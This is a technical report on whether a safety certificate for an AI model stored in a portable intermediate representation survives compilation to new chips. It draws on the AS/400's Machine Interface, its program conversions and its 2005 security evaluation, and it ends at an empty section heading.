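# Certifying an AI model in a portable intermediate form: the AS/400 precedent and the hardware changes that void the certificate

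## What is certified, and what must hold for it to carry over

A trained AI model is a long list of numbers and a recipe for combining them, neither of which depends on a particular chip. Engineers can store both in an intermediate representation (IR), a form between the program that trained the model and the instructions a chip executes. A compiler then translates the IR into instructions for whatever chip they have. IBM did the same with ordinary programs on its AS/400 business computers, storing each program as instructions for an abstract machine and retranslating it when the processor changed.

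If a model is stored in a portable form, someone could check its safety once, record the finding, and rely on it for every later chip, including chips not yet designed. Whether the finding carries over depends on what it covers and on everything between the stored form and the running model.

### One model, from training to a chip

LeNet-5, a network that reads handwritten digits, is small enough to follow through the whole process. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti, 2023) lists it operator by operator. During training, a framework such as PyTorch adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that multiply its inputs, until its answers on example images are mostly right. After that the weights stay fixed, and the framework exports the network as a text file describing the computation and a set of data files holding the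 weights.

The computation processes a 32-by-32-pixel image in thirteen steps. A convolution slides six small grids of weights over the image, the next step replaces negative results with zero, and a third keeps the largest value in each block of four. These three steps then repeat with sixteen larger grids. The next step reshapes the result into one row of 400 numbers. Three layers then compute weighted sums, with negative results again replaced by zero between layers. The final step, softmax, turns the ten output scores (one per digit) into probabilities.

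Each step is an operator. The operators and the arrays of numbers passed between them form a graph without loops, so there is always an order in which to work through it. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) defines an intermediate representation (IR) as a program representation that is independent of machine and source language and gives analysis and transformation a stable target. An exported graph like this fits the definition.

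The compiler selects a routine for each operator, assigns data to memory and orders the operations. Gauffriau and colleagues did this step by hand for another small network, on an NVIDIA Jetson Xavier board. They gave the same 100 random inputs to the board and to a PyTorch version of the same description, and the results differed by about 0.0000001 on average. They could not remove the difference because they could not determine which convolution algorithm PyTorch had used. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) calls the end result the "target model", which consists of the implemented network plus the hardware, software and settings that run it.

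A language model goes through the same chain at a much larger scale. It outputs a score for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Under greedy decoding, the software always appends the highest-scoring token to the text and runs the model again. The gap between the best and second-best scores is the decision margin, and it can be tiny. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows one question on which "have" led "know" by 46.65 to 46.64 percent. In another run of the same model on the same question, "know" led by 49.75 to 43.91 percent, and the two answers differed from that word on.

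### Rounding and the order of a sum

A chip stores each value in a fixed number of bits. One bit gives the sign, some give an exponent (a power of two), and the rest give the fraction, which holds the significant digits. NVIDIA's white paper *Floating Point and IEEE 754 Compliance for NVIDIA GPUs* gives the example of −192, stored as a minus sign, an exponent of 7 and the number 1.5, since 2^7 × 1.5 is 192. The formats that matter for AI differ mostly in how many bits they leave for the fraction.

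| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Next number after 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 (double precision) | 11 | 52 | about 1.0000000000000002 |
| FP32 (single precision) | 8 | 23 | about 1.00000012 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | about 1.0078 |
| FP8, variant E4M3 | 4 | 3 | 1.125 |
| FP8, variant E5M2 | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

Yuan and colleagues store the value 1.00012 in several formats. FP32 keeps it to about seven decimal places, while BF16 rounds it to exactly 1. The two FP8 formats are coarser still, and the one with the wider range has a maximum of 57,344. *OCP 8-bit Floating Point Specification (OFP8)* (Micikevicius, Oberman and colleagues, 2023) defines how the bits encode a number and how to convert wider formats into FP8. It expressly excludes arithmetic on FP8 numbers, so two chips can both conform and still add differently. A draft IEEE standard, P3109, would define operations as well as formats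 (Fitzgibbon, Wintersteiger and Sarnoff, 2026, *Novel Aspects of IEEE SA P3109 Arithmetic Formats for Machine Learning*).

Rounding can make the same calculation give different results at different precisions. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) compute 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 and get 0 in single precision and 1 in double. From 2^24 (16,777,216) upward, single precision can represent only even integers. Adding 1 gives a number halfway between two of them, which the chip rounds back down to 16,777,216, so the subtraction gives 0. Double precision has enough digits to keep the 1.

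The order of addition matters too, even when the number format stays the same. In single precision, (1 + 1) + 2^24 − 2^24 gives 2, because the intermediate sum, 16,777,218, is even and the chip can store it. Reordering the sum as (1 + 2^24) + 1 − 2^24 gives 0, because each 1 is lost to rounding when it is added to 2^24.

Both answers are legitimate under IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic. According to IEEE (2019), the input values, the sequence of operations and the destination formats together determine each result. The standard defines the result of each operation but leaves the sequence to the user. Hardware can also merge operations. Many chips offer a fused multiply-add, which computes a product and a sum with one rounding instead of two. In an example from NVIDIA's white paper, the same few lines of code returned 0 on a processor without that instruction and 2^−46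 on a GPU with it. Both results were correct under the standard.

Neural networks consist largely of long sums. Each output of LeNet-5's second convolution adds up 150 products and a constant, and each output of its first weighted-sum layer adds up 400. The order in which a chip adds the terms is called the reduction order. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) explains that on NVIDIA hardware, the chip and the software each determine part of this order. The chip's matrix unit multiplies small blocks of numbers and adds the products, and no program can change the order it uses within a single instruction. Software determines the order at every level above that. In some routines, parallel threads add their parts as they finish, so the order depends on scheduling and the result can vary between two runs on the same chip.

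A new chip tends to change several of these things at once. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), NVIDIA's libraries choose among many multiplication routines based on chip architecture and array shape, and the matrix units of successive generations differ in how many digits they carry internally. The same paper notes that a multiplication nominally in FP32 typically runs in a shorter format that keeps ten fraction bits of each input, unless someone switches that off.

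### What a certificate contains

A certificate records a finding, backed by evidence, that a named artefact has a stated property under stated assumptions. For LeNet-5, the artefact could be one graph file with its weight files. The property could be that no change of up to 0.1 in any pixel of a given image alters the digit the network outputs. The evidence could be a proof from a verification program, and the assumptions could be that the network runs in single-precision arithmetic with a fixed reduction order.

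Formal verification has long had a similar structure. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) describes a verifier that takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property, and answers yes or no, sometimes with a proof. Some authors reserve the word "certificate" for that proof. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* uses it for a proof that comes with a compiled program and that the user can check without trusting whoever produced it. This report needs the wider sense because much of the evidence about AI models is test results.

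Two of the four parts, the graph and the property, are easy to get wrong without noticing. George and colleagues point out that a robustness certificate for a graph with the wrong padding at the image borders is still valid, but for a computation nobody intended. Even a flawless proof gives no protection if the property is badly chosen. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) says that its own proposed certificate proves that the encoded condition holds, but not that the condition captures safety.

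A certificate is void when an assumption fails and the evidence therefore no longer supports the claim. The claim may still be true. Suppose someone moves the LeNet-5 above to a chip that computes in BF16. The proof assumed single precision, so the certificate is void, but the network may still read that image correctly under every permitted change of pixels. Showing that the claim is false would require finding a permitted change that makes the network misread the image. seL4 is an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness, and its developers treat the proof this way. *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the proof takes for granted, including some 340 lines of hand-written assembly code on ARM processors and hardware that works as the formal model predicts. The page concludes that on faulty hardware the proof's predictions "do not apply", although the kernel may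 still run correctly.

### Four kinds of property

Structural properties concern which operators and data paths exist. Without doing any arithmetic, an inspector can see from LeNet-5's graph that it has thirteen steps, that no output feeds back into an earlier step, and that only the image and the stored weights influence the scores.

A proved property limits a network's outputs for a whole set of inputs, most of which nobody will ever test. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form: for every input x, if x satisfies a condition P, then the network's output satisfies a condition Q. Its example is an aircraft collision-avoidance network that takes five measurements, such as distance and relative speed, and returns one of five pieces of advice. One property its engineers specified is that the network never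 advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Here P is a range for each of the five measurements, and Q is that the advice is not "clear of conflict".

Most safety claims about language models report measurements, such as the percentage of harmful requests in a test set that the model refused, or the percentage of questions it answered falsely. Valot and colleagues describe the same practice for neural networks in aircraft, where developers compute an error figure over a test set and check that it stays within a bound. The result covers the inputs in the test set and extends to others only by statistical inference. Measuring a graph also requires running it, so the evidence for a measured property always involves a particular chip, even when the certificate names only the graph.

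The graph does not contain the physical properties of the running system, such as how long an answer takes, how often the hardware makes an error, and whether one program can disturb or spy on another. Gauffriau and colleagues timed their network over ten runs on the Xavier board, and with identical code the slowest run took 54 milliseconds and the fastest took 16. Because the parts of their program shared one GPU, they also did not guarantee that those parts were isolated from each other. seL4's proof that secrets do not leak does not cover leaks through timing.

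### The argument in five premises

Suppose someone wants to rely on an exported graph's certificate for a chip released years later. The certified property carries over if all of the following conditions hold.

1. **The IR fixes what the model computes.** "What" can be more or less exact here. Valot and colleagues distinguish four levels of description. The loosest gives only the mathematics, over ideal numbers. The next adds the number format and what happens on overflow, and the one after that adds the order of every elementary operation. The strictest also assigns each operation to hardware, down to rounding and fused multiply-adds. A certificate about operators and data paths needs little of this. A certificate that promises bitwise identical outputs, equal in every bit, needs all of it.

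2. **The evidence establishes the property of that computation.** One graph can stand for several computations. In the notation of George and colleagues, a graph G read over the real numbers and the same G read over FP32 are two different functions, and a proof about one is not automatically a proof about the other. Cordeiro and colleagues add that verification programs work on the exported graph, which may already differ from the network that the developers trained.

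3. **The compiler preserves whatever the property depends on.** Leroy's compiler, CompCert, turns a large subset of the C language into processor instructions and comes with a machine-checked proof of this premise for ordinary programs: if the source program meets a specification, so does the compiled one. Leroy considered demanding identical behaviour and rejected it as too strong, partly because C lets a compiler choose among several orders of evaluation. For a neural network, the corresponding requirement is semantics preservation, meaning that the model on the target hardware computes what the trained model was specified to compute. Valot and colleagues allow a tolerance. If the requirement permits a worst error of 0.10 on the test set and the trained model's worst error is 0.07, the running model may differ from the trained one by up to 0.03 on any test input and still pass.

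4. **The new chip behaves as the compiler assumes.** A compiler contains a picture of the hardware: which instructions exist, how they round, how many digits the matrix unit carries, what memory one program may touch. Even a proof about the compiler is a proof relative to that picture. It covers neither a chip that departs from its documentation nor behaviour that the documentation leaves out.

5. **Nothing outside the graph, such as the sampler or serving software, alters the property.** The sampler is the code that picks a token from the scores, and it may draw at random where the certificate assumed greedy decoding. Serving software groups the requests of many users and splits large models over several chips. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) counts such splitting among the things that change the order of operations.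 Cordeiro and colleagues write the complete system as u ∘ f ∘ e, where f is the network, e converts the real situation into numbers and u converts the numbers back into an action. A bound on f says nothing about a faulty e. In the aircraft example, a conversion that confused feet with metres would defeat the proof without touching the network.

An assessor can settle premises 1 and 2 when issuing the certificate, using the graph and the evidence. Premises 3 and 4 come up again with every new chip, because a new chip needs new compiler code, and premise 5 comes up with every new deployment. To check a model only once, an assessor would have to ensure in advance that premises 3 to 5 will hold for hardware and software that do not exist yet.

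## How the AS/400 ran old programs on new processors

IBM introduced the AS/400, a computer for business data processing, in 1988 as the successor to its System/38. It later sold the line as iSeries and System i, and renamed the operating system from OS/400 to i5/OS and then to IBM i. In 2008, a customer could still run a program first compiled for a System/38 without its source code, even though the newer processor had different instructions and longer addresses. For a safety certificate to be portable, the safety property it certifies would have to still hold after the same kind of move.

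### Which layer was portable

Applications run on OS/400, and both sit above the Machine Interface (MI), an abstract instruction set that no processor runs directly. The Licensed Internal Code, IBM's hardware-dependent software, sits between the MI and the processor. According to IBM's *AS/400 System Architecture*, the company rewrites sections of this code when it changes the hardware, so that the MI stays the same.

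The portable part of the system is the program template, a description of one program in MI terms from which the system can generate instructions for a new processor. IBM had to rewrite the Licensed Internal Code, which sits between programs and the processor. The template corresponds to a model's exported graph, and the translator, a component of the Licensed Internal Code, corresponds to the compiler.

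In April 1995 the trade publication Tech Monitor reported that the rewritten Licensed Internal Code for the upcoming processors ran to more than a million lines of C++. The article, which relied partly on unnamed sources, also reported that IBM had already replaced some of the older code in an earlier release, mainly the routines that spread data over several disks, and that customers on that release had lost disk sectors. If the report was right, a program could lose data even if its template was correct, because the fault was below the MI.

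IBM also put some of the system's validity and authorization checks in this lower layer. A security finding about those checks therefore partly concerns code that changes with the hardware. The 2005 security certificate for a successor system listed three machine models.

### From source code to program object

Suppose a programmer writes a payroll program in RPG, a language for business applications. The compiler turns the source code into an MI representation, and the translator turns that into instructions for the machine's processor. *i5/OS V6R1* (Baker, 2008), a presentation for IBM customers, shows both results in a single program object, as the hardware instructions and the "creation data" from which the system can make them again. When the program runs, the processor executes the stored instructions and doesn't need the MI representation.

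On most computers, "compiling" means turning source code into processor instructions. In a 1997 mailing-list post, Blair Wyman, an IBM programmer who had spent years on this software, divided that process on the AS/400 into two steps. Compiling turns source code into the MI representation, and translation, which Wyman regarded as part of the machine, turns that representation into processor instructions. Programs moved to a new processor therefore had to be translated again but not recompiled.

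The MI also permits only defined operations on each type of object, and changing a program's hardware instructions is not a supported one. A customer therefore cannot patch a payroll program the way a user of another system might edit an executable file. However, *IBM i Program Conversion* (Charlton, Gardiner and colleagues, 2010) mentions people altering the instructions with a service tool. Baker calls such alterations rare and says IBM's analysis command cannot find them.

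Retranslation removes them, because the translator builds the new instructions from the template and ignores the old ones. Charlton and colleagues suggest that customers who do not know a software vendor well convert its programs during installation as a precaution. The same step would be useful for certified models, since it rebuilds the running code from the certified form. However, it requires trusting the translator completely, and IBM's manuals contain no correctness proof for the translator comparable to CompCert's.

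### Retranslation on a new machine

To move the payroll program to a new machine, the customer saves the program object from the old one and restores it on the new one. If the stored instructions do not suit the new system, the translator reads the creation data, generates new instructions and replaces the program object. IBM calls this "program conversion". The program keeps its name, its library (the AS/400's equivalent of a folder) and its owner.

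For the 2008 conversion, customers could choose to convert a program while restoring it, at a time they scheduled, or when someone first called it. Baker reports that conversion took an average of under a second per program on the fastest processors and under four seconds on the slowest, but longer for programs made of many modules. If several jobs call an unconverted program at once, the first job converts it and the others wait. Charlton and colleagues warn developers that an application's built-in time limit might expire before the conversion finishes.

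Conversion also removes any digital signature on the program. A signature lets a customer check that an object came from the expected source and hasn't been modified since. Conversion modifies the object, even if the developer regards it as the same program. A certificate attached to a compiled model would likewise become invalid the first time the model was retranslated. To remain valid, the certificate would have to identify only the portable form, and someone would need another way to establish that the compiled model came from it.

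### Three mass conversions

Charlton and colleagues count three times that IBM had customers convert all their MI programs. The first was in 1988, with the move from the System/38 to the AS/400.

The second came in 1995, when IBM replaced the AS/400's processors with 64-bit ones derived from its PowerPC design. The old processors were CISC (complex instruction set computing) and used 48-bit addresses. The new ones were RISC (reduced instruction set computing) and had a different instruction set. According to IBM, customers saved their programs on the old machines, restored them on the new ones, and then had full 64-bit programs. IBM says that on other systems the same move would have meant recompiling, and sometimes rewriting, programs that would still run in 32-bit mode.

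Accounts differ on whether the MI changed. Morgan (2007), in *i5/OS V6R1*, writes that IBM had to change the interface in 1988 and 1995 and was about to do so again. Wyman wrote that it "did not change from CISC to RISC", with tiny exceptions. Wyman worked on the move, so that account deserves more weight for 1995. The accounts also conflict less than they seem to, because IBM typically enhances the MI in each release. Adding operations to an interface doesn't break old templates, as long as the existing operations keep their meaning.

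The third conversion came in March 2008 with release V6R1 of the system software, also written 6.1. IBM had changed the format of program objects, so every older MI program needed conversion. The old instructions were unusable under the new release even if the program stayed on the same machine with the same processor. A program created on 6.1 also needed conversion before it could run on an earlier release.

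Part of the reason was memory. IBM gives each job a large memory area called teraspace, which earlier releases had partly emulated in software and 6.1 supported directly in hardware. In one severe case, the emulation had made an application six times slower. Under some conditions, the earlier releases also let one job accidentally refer to another job's teraspace, but from 6.1 the allocations were strictly local. A program could therefore become better isolated from other jobs without any change to its source code or template.

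IBM has since recommended retranslating programs for security as well as speed. *Retranslation Could Boost Performance* (Morgan, 2019) quotes IBM's advice that a converted program uses "the latest integrity enhancements available" and can be more secure as a result. If so, two translations of the same template can differ in how well they resist attack, and an assessor who examined only the template could not detect the difference.

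### Observability, and the templates that customers had deleted

Conversion works only if the creation data still exists. This data is part of the stored information that IBM calls observability, which the system also uses for tasks such as debugging. Programs on the older machines ran without it, and it took up a lot of disk space. Tech Monitor put the templates at 75 percent of the disk space that RPG programs occupied. Morgan recalls that disk storage cost about $10 per megabyte in the early 1990s, and that customers deleted whatever seemed to have no effect.

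In 1995 those customers had programs that the new machines could not run. They could recompile from source, which Tech Monitor expected to take a typical customer one to three days. But many had lost track of their source files, and some no longer had them. Two American companies offered to reconstruct the missing templates for 75 cents to $1.25 per line of RPG, so a 10,000-line application would have cost $7,500 to $12,500, and each module could take weeks. Morgan blames a lack of information, saying that customers did not know how their programs worked internally and that IBM had published no guide to the transition.

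IBM changed the design before the next conversion. According to IBM's *ILE Concepts* (2022), removing observability from a program built for release V5R1 or later hides the creation data instead of deleting it. The operating system cannot use the hidden data, but the machine can still translate it. By 2008, a program lacked the necessary data only if it or one of its modules targeted an older release and someone had removed the data.

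This solved the conversion problem, but an outside assessor still could not read the hidden form to compare a program's creation data with a certified original. A company that ships a model only as compiled code, to save space or protect its design, would put its customers in the same position as AS/400 customers in 1995. If it also shipped the graph in a form that only the compiler could read, customers could move the model to new chips but would have to trust the company that the graph was the certified one.

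IBM also warned people earlier the second time. In July 2007, eight months before V6R1, it released a draft of its conversion guide, together with a command that lists the programs that will not convert and estimates how long the rest will take. In one sample report, 291 of the 293 objects in a library need conversion, which should take an estimated 31 minutes and 38 seconds, and 55 of the 293 will lose an attribute such as a digital signature. The only remedies for a program without creation data were to recompile it or get a new version from the supplier.

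Rich Loeber of Kisco Information Systems, a software vendor, was not reassured and expected "about the same level of pain" as in 1995. The early reports in Baker's presentation are much more positive, though IBM selected them. The head of IT at Busch & Partner wrote that conversion was fast and error-free and that all the company's programs worked. S4i Systems called its conversion painless but had to issue a fix because some of its installation routines dated from before V5R1.

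### Where the processor could still show through

A program that runs after conversion may not compute exactly what it did before. This is rarely a problem for much business software. A payroll program that adds whole numbers of cents, for example, gets the same total in any order, as long as the total fits in the space provided. Programs that use floating-point numbers don't have this guarantee, and IBM's manual describes several ways translation can affect them.

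The clearest example is an option called Maf, which lets the translator use fused multiply-add instructions, which round once instead of twice. IBM states that programs run faster with the option but that "computational results may be affected". The option does not specify which operations to merge, so a later translator could in principle merge different ones. A developer who needs the intermediate rounding can forbid the instructions with NoMaf.

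Another option, FoldFloat, lets the system evaluate constant floating-point expressions during translation instead of at run time. This can affect a program that changes its rounding settings while running, because those settings are not known during translation. IBM notes that the default for any of these options may change from one release to the next. When the system converts a program automatically, the program still runs, but the system ignores any options its developer chose that the release does not support, and marks each with an asterisk in the program's description.

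Optimization can expose existing bugs. If a program reads a variable before giving it a value, the result may depend on how aggressively the translator has rearranged the code. IBM strongly suggests doing final tests at the optimization level of the released program, because some bugs appear only at higher levels. IBM (2008) adds in its performance guide for that year's release that many programming languages deliberately leave compilers some latitude, and that code may behave unexpectedly if the programmer does not know this.

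Programs that do several things at once can also depend on the order in which a processor makes changes to memory visible. In an IBM example, two variables, X and Y, both start at 0. One thread of the program sets Y to 1 and then X to 1, while another prints X and then Y. IBM lists "1, 0" as a possible result, even though the first thread set Y before X. Threads may see each other's changes out of order unless the programmer adds synchronizing operations, which keep the order fixed whatever optimizations the machine uses. A program without them could work for years on one processor and fail on the next, even if the template was the same and the translator made no mistake.

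In each of these cases, the program's specification allows more than one behaviour, and the translator or the processor determines which one occurs. Neural networks have the same problem on a larger scale, in every long sum they compute. The AS/400's success with business programs is therefore good evidence that a stable interface can preserve ordinary functions across processors, but much weaker evidence that it can preserve floating-point results.

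### Code that adapts to the processor

Before release 6.1, IBM's translator used only instructions that every machine supporting a given release could execute. A program translated for that release could then run unchanged on any of those machines, but new processor features might go unused for years. Since 6.1, the translator has by default used whatever features the current machine has, which IBM calls adaptive code generation.

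The system keeps a list of the processor features that each program requires. The patent application *Method, apparatus, and computer program product for adaptively generating code* (Donovan, Godtland and colleagues, 2007) describes comparing this list with the processor's features when someone restores the program or asks to run it. Suppose a company converts its payroll program on a machine with a POWER6 processor, and the new instructions use that processor's decimal floating-point unit. The machine breaks down, and the company switches to an older one with a POWER5. When payroll first starts there, the system finds that a required feature is missing, translates the program again without using it, and runs the result, so the user might notice only a delay.

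Software vendors had reason to dislike this conversion, because a converted program contains different hardware instructions from the one the vendor shipped. IBM concedes that this might affect how the vendor supports its customers, so it offers a setting, CodeGenTarget=Common, that restricts a program to features available on every machine the target release supports. The program may run more slowly, but customers on that release run the same instructions the vendor tested.

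The same setting can produce different translations over time, because the features that count as common depend on the release. For IBM i 7.2 they include those of POWER6, and for 7.3 those of POWER7 as well. A developer can also tune a program for a particular processor model, but when the system re-creates the program, it tunes the new version for the processor then in use, regardless of that choice.

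### What IBM promised to keep the same

IBM's main commitment was to preserve program functionality. It describes the MI as a way to ensure that programs "continue to run correctly" on different hardware, whether the change is one added instruction or a whole new instruction set. IBM writes that a converted program has different hardware instructions but "the program functionality remains the same". This cannot mean that results are bitwise identical, because the same manual warns that multiply-add instructions may affect what a program computes.

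Charlton and colleagues are specific about the rest. Their account of the 2008 conversion, together with IBM's statement about functionality, gives the following picture.

| Aspect of the program | After conversion |
|---|---|
| Name, library and owner | Same as before |
| Functionality | Same as before, except where the program relied on unsupported alterations or reserved privileges |
| Hardware instructions | New |
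| Size | Usually a few percent larger in total |
| Date of last change | Time of the conversion |
| Digital signature | Gone |
| Speed gained from profiling (tuning to typical data) | Lost if someone had removed the profiling data |
| Operating-system privileges ("system state") | Reduced to those of an ordinary application |

The change in the last row could alter what a program does. IBM reserved system state for the operating system, but earlier releases had let customers load other programs that used it, and some of those had caused system crashes. After conversion, such programs ran with ordinary privileges, and Charlton and colleagues acknowledge that this can affect how they work. IBM preserved the behaviour that the MI defined, so programs that depended on any other behaviour lost it.

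Although the template was unchanged, Charlton and colleagues advise developers to test their applications for 6.1 with the same methods as for any other release.

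## What the AS/400 line's security certificate covered

In August 2005 the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), a US government programme for evaluating security products, certified i5/OS V5R3, the AS/400 line's operating system two releases before the 2008 conversion. The certificate applied to three computers, the eServer models 520, 550 and 570. NIAP's *IBM i5/OS V5R3 Validation Report* (2005) describes the system's lower-level interfaces, including the MI, as "essentially static regardless of the underlying hardware". A static interface did not justify certifying every machine, because the security claim also depended on the translator and the chip.

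### The evaluated configuration

The evaluation followed the Common Criteria, an international standard for checking security claims about computer products. Under this standard, a laboratory checks the product against a document called the Security Target, which describes the product's components, security functions and underlying assumptions. Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) wrote the Security Target for IBM and also carried out the evaluation, while government-appointed validators watched the tests and reviewed the results.

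According to SAIC's *IBM i5/OS V5R3 Security Target* (2005), users had to log in with a name and password, permissions controlled access to about 50 types of object, and the system kept a log of security-relevant actions. The system also had to stop untrusted programs from tampering with the operating system and keep different users' programs separate. The separation claim depended most on the hardware.

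The certificate was at Evaluation Assurance Level 4 (EAL 4) on a seven-level scale, with an extra requirement for handling reports of flaws. A higher level means that the evaluators examined more evidence, not that the product has more security features. IBM (2006) explains in its configuration guide that the evidence at this level includes a subset of the implementation and procedures against tampering during development and delivery. EAL 4 does not require a formal proof, so IBM only had to argue informally that its design documents and software matched.

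The certificate applied to one exact combination of hardware, software and settings, called the evaluated configuration. The certified product included the hardware, which consisted of the three models with their memory, disk drives, network and disk controllers, tape drive and CD-ROM drive, plus a console and keyboard. The evaluation excluded customers' applications, their workstations, all cryptographic algorithms and a coprocessor that helps start the machine. It covered only machines with a single partition. IBM's software could divide one computer into several partitions, each with its own copy of the operating system, so a customer who split a model 550 in two left the evaluated configuration without changing any hardware.

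SAIC tested all three models. Its team repeated a sample of IBM's tests, then added 19 tests of the security functions and 12 penetration tests, in which testers try to break in. None of the added tests found a failure. That is reassuring about those three models, but they all used IBM's POWER5 processor, so the results are weak evidence about a processor with a different design.

NIAP also cautioned that the product was not meant for potentially malicious environments such as the Internet, and that nobody had tested whether an attacker could make it stop responding. The evaluation assumed cooperative users, competent and honest administrators, and a locked room.

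### How the system kept programs apart

Ordinary programs ran in "user state", without the privileges the operating system had in "system state". Most of the operating system's objects were in a protected area called the system domain, which a user-state program could reach only through approved interfaces. A program that could change its own state could get around those interfaces, so IBM blocked the MI instructions needed to change state.

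NIAP compares the blocked MI instructions to the privileged instructions that many processors reject when an ordinary program issues them. The AS/400 line stopped some of the blocked MI instructions earlier, because the translator did not translate them and so never produced a program that contained them. Programmers also could not write processor instructions directly, because administrators controlled which compilers and translators were available.

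This works only if every program on the machine has gone through the approved translator. Otherwise, someone could prepare a program elsewhere, insert forbidden instructions and restore it from tape. IBM's guidance therefore gave administrators procedures to stop anyone from bringing in programs without retranslating them. The restore function also rejected programs that the evaluated configuration did not allow. SAIC says someone might have altered such programs with IBM's service tools.

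Installing a different translator took the machine out of the evaluated configuration, so it would have voided the certificate even if the machine had remained just as secure. NIAP adds that a substitute translator could not have created a program object anyway. MI programs can write data only into storage areas called spaces, and a space cannot have the object type "program".

The hardware provided two further protections. The first was a tag bit that marked valid pointers, the pieces of data that tell a program where to find an object. Without this protection, a program that could write any address into a pointer could reach other people's objects. If a program tried to change a pointer without using an MI instruction designed for the purpose, the hardware cleared the bit, and no MI instruction would then accept that data as a pointer. The translator also helped prevent such access by controlling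 how programs could obtain some kinds of address.

The second was storage protection. As it executed each instruction, the processor checked whether the page of memory involved was protected. This let a user-state program read certain system tables, for example, but not change them. Storage protection also guarded some of the operating system's internal records outside the system domain.

### Which layer each assumption belonged to

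The two evaluation documents make it possible to sort the security argument by layer.

| Assumption | Layer | A change that would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Programs can write data only into spaces, and a space cannot become a program | MI | New MI rules |
| An MI instruction accepts a pointer only to the type of object it works on | MI | New MI rules |
| No user program contains instructions that the translator should have blocked | Translator | Another translator, or a program restored without retranslation |
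| Tampering with a pointer clears its tag bit | Chip | A processor without tag bits |
| User-state programs cannot write to protected pages | Chip | A processor that checks pages differently |
| Log entries carry the right time | Hardware clock, which i5/OS synchronizes at startup | A missing or unreliable clock |
| Attached devices do not leak data | Peripherals | A new kind of device |
| The machine has one partition and only approved translators | Administrator | A different setup |

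Only the first two rows describe properties of the portable interface, and even those need software to enforce them, so an unchanged MI rule could fail on a new machine because of a mistake in the rewritten Licensed Internal Code.

The row on peripherals comes from the validators' comments. They noted that programs might pass information to each other through a device's status registers, the small stores where a device reports its condition. They knew of no such leak on the three models but warned that future peripherals might allow one. A customer could therefore introduce a leak by plugging in a new device, even if the processor, the translator and every program stayed the same.

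### A processor without tag bits

Suppose IBM had built a new processor without tag bits and written a new translator for it. Once customers had converted their existing programs, all of them would have run correctly. The lack of tag bits would not have affected ordinary programs, such as payroll, because they do not forge pointers.

Suppose a clerk is allowed to open a timesheet file but not the salary file. The clerk writes a program that obtains a valid pointer to the timesheets and then overwrites part of it with the location of the salary file. On a model 550, overwriting the pointer clears its tag bit, so the MI instruction that tries to use it fails. The new processor has no tag bit to clear, so the altered data still looks like a valid pointer, and the program reads the salary file unless some other check stops it.

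Even without tag bits, some of the other checks might well stop a forged pointer. Storage protection would still guard the pages it covered, and the operating system might still protect objects in the system domain. IBM could also have written a translator that checked every pointer in software, which would be slower but perhaps just as safe. Programs might therefore still be unable to reach each other's data, but the 2005 certificate would be void because its argument relied on tag bits and nobody would have evaluated the replacement.

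A startup test might reveal the problem. The Security Target required the system to test, at startup or when an administrator asked, that the underlying machine provided what the security functions assumed. These tests would fail on the new processor if they tried to tamper with a pointer, but would pass if they looked only for faulty memory and wrong arithmetic. IBM's tests of domain protection or SAIC's penetration tests might also expose the gap, but only if somebody ran them again on the new machine.

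### Portable function and portable assurance

Portable function means that a program does the same job on a new processor, and portable assurance means that the evidence for a property still supports it there. The AS/400 line's three mass conversions are evidence mainly of portable function, because running a payroll program tests only whether permitted operations still work. A security claim concerns operations that must fail, including some that no honest program attempts.

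An evaluator also could not find all the evidence at the MI. NIAP observes that IBM could replace everything beneath it without affecting applications or the operating system. The parts beneath it that mattered to an evaluator included the translator, the tag bits and the storage protection.

Even with perfect tag bits, a new processor would have needed a new translator if its instructions differed. The validators had called the translator's role in keeping programs apart "critical" and told customers to use only translators approved for the evaluated configuration. Using a new translator to run programs on the new processor therefore took the machine out of that configuration. To extend the assurance to the new processor, IBM would have had to show that the new translator still left out every blocked instruction and still controlled addresses as before.

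The same division applies to an AI model that several customers share. Suppose a certificate claims that one customer's text can never influence the answers another receives. An inspector could confirm from the graph that no operator combines different customers' texts, but those texts may still pass through the same chip's memory. If a new chip separates users differently, the evidence for the claim no longer applies, even though every answer in an ordinary test may stay the same.

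### Whether the three models reflected doubt or procedure

The short list of machines may simply reflect which models IBM chose to submit for testing. A Common Criteria certificate always identifies a particular product, and the report's statement that the certificate "applies only to the specific version" evaluated would be expected in any such document. NIAP says only that i5/OS runs on a variety of IBM machines, "of which three models are covered by this evaluation". It reports no failure on any other model and gives no technical reason for leaving the others out.

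This probably explains why the three models were named. Naming them does not imply that i5/OS was less secure on another POWER5 machine with the same processor features, and testing all three does not indicate any particular worry about differences among them. But SAIC included the tag bits, storage protection and the clock in its account of how the product met its requirements, and both evaluation documents list IBM's proprietary processor documentation among the evidence. Even if looser rules had allowed certification of "any iSeries computer", the security argument would still have needed those features on each one.

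An older claim about the same line was broader. Before the Common Criteria, the US Defense Department rated systems under a standard known as the Orange Book, in which class C2 required individual logins, access control and auditing. IBM's *iSeries Handbook* says that OS/400 "enables" iSeries servers to operate at the C2 level of trust. This is the manufacturer's description of what its software makes possible across a whole family of machines, and it does not name any model that an evaluator had tested. It therefore cannot serve as an example of a security finding that carried over from one processor to the next.

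The 2005 certificate remained valid for about seven years. sec-certs' *IBM i5/OS V5R3MO running on IBM eServer models 520, 550, and 570*, an entry in a public database of security certificates, lists it as archived, with 6 September 2012 as its last day of validity. The entry lists no maintenance updates, which can extend a certificate to a changed product. The end date probably has nothing to do with IBM's hardware. sec-certs gives the same date for an unrelated American firewall certified four months later, so someone most likely archived a batch of old certificates together.

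## What portable model formats fix and what they leave open

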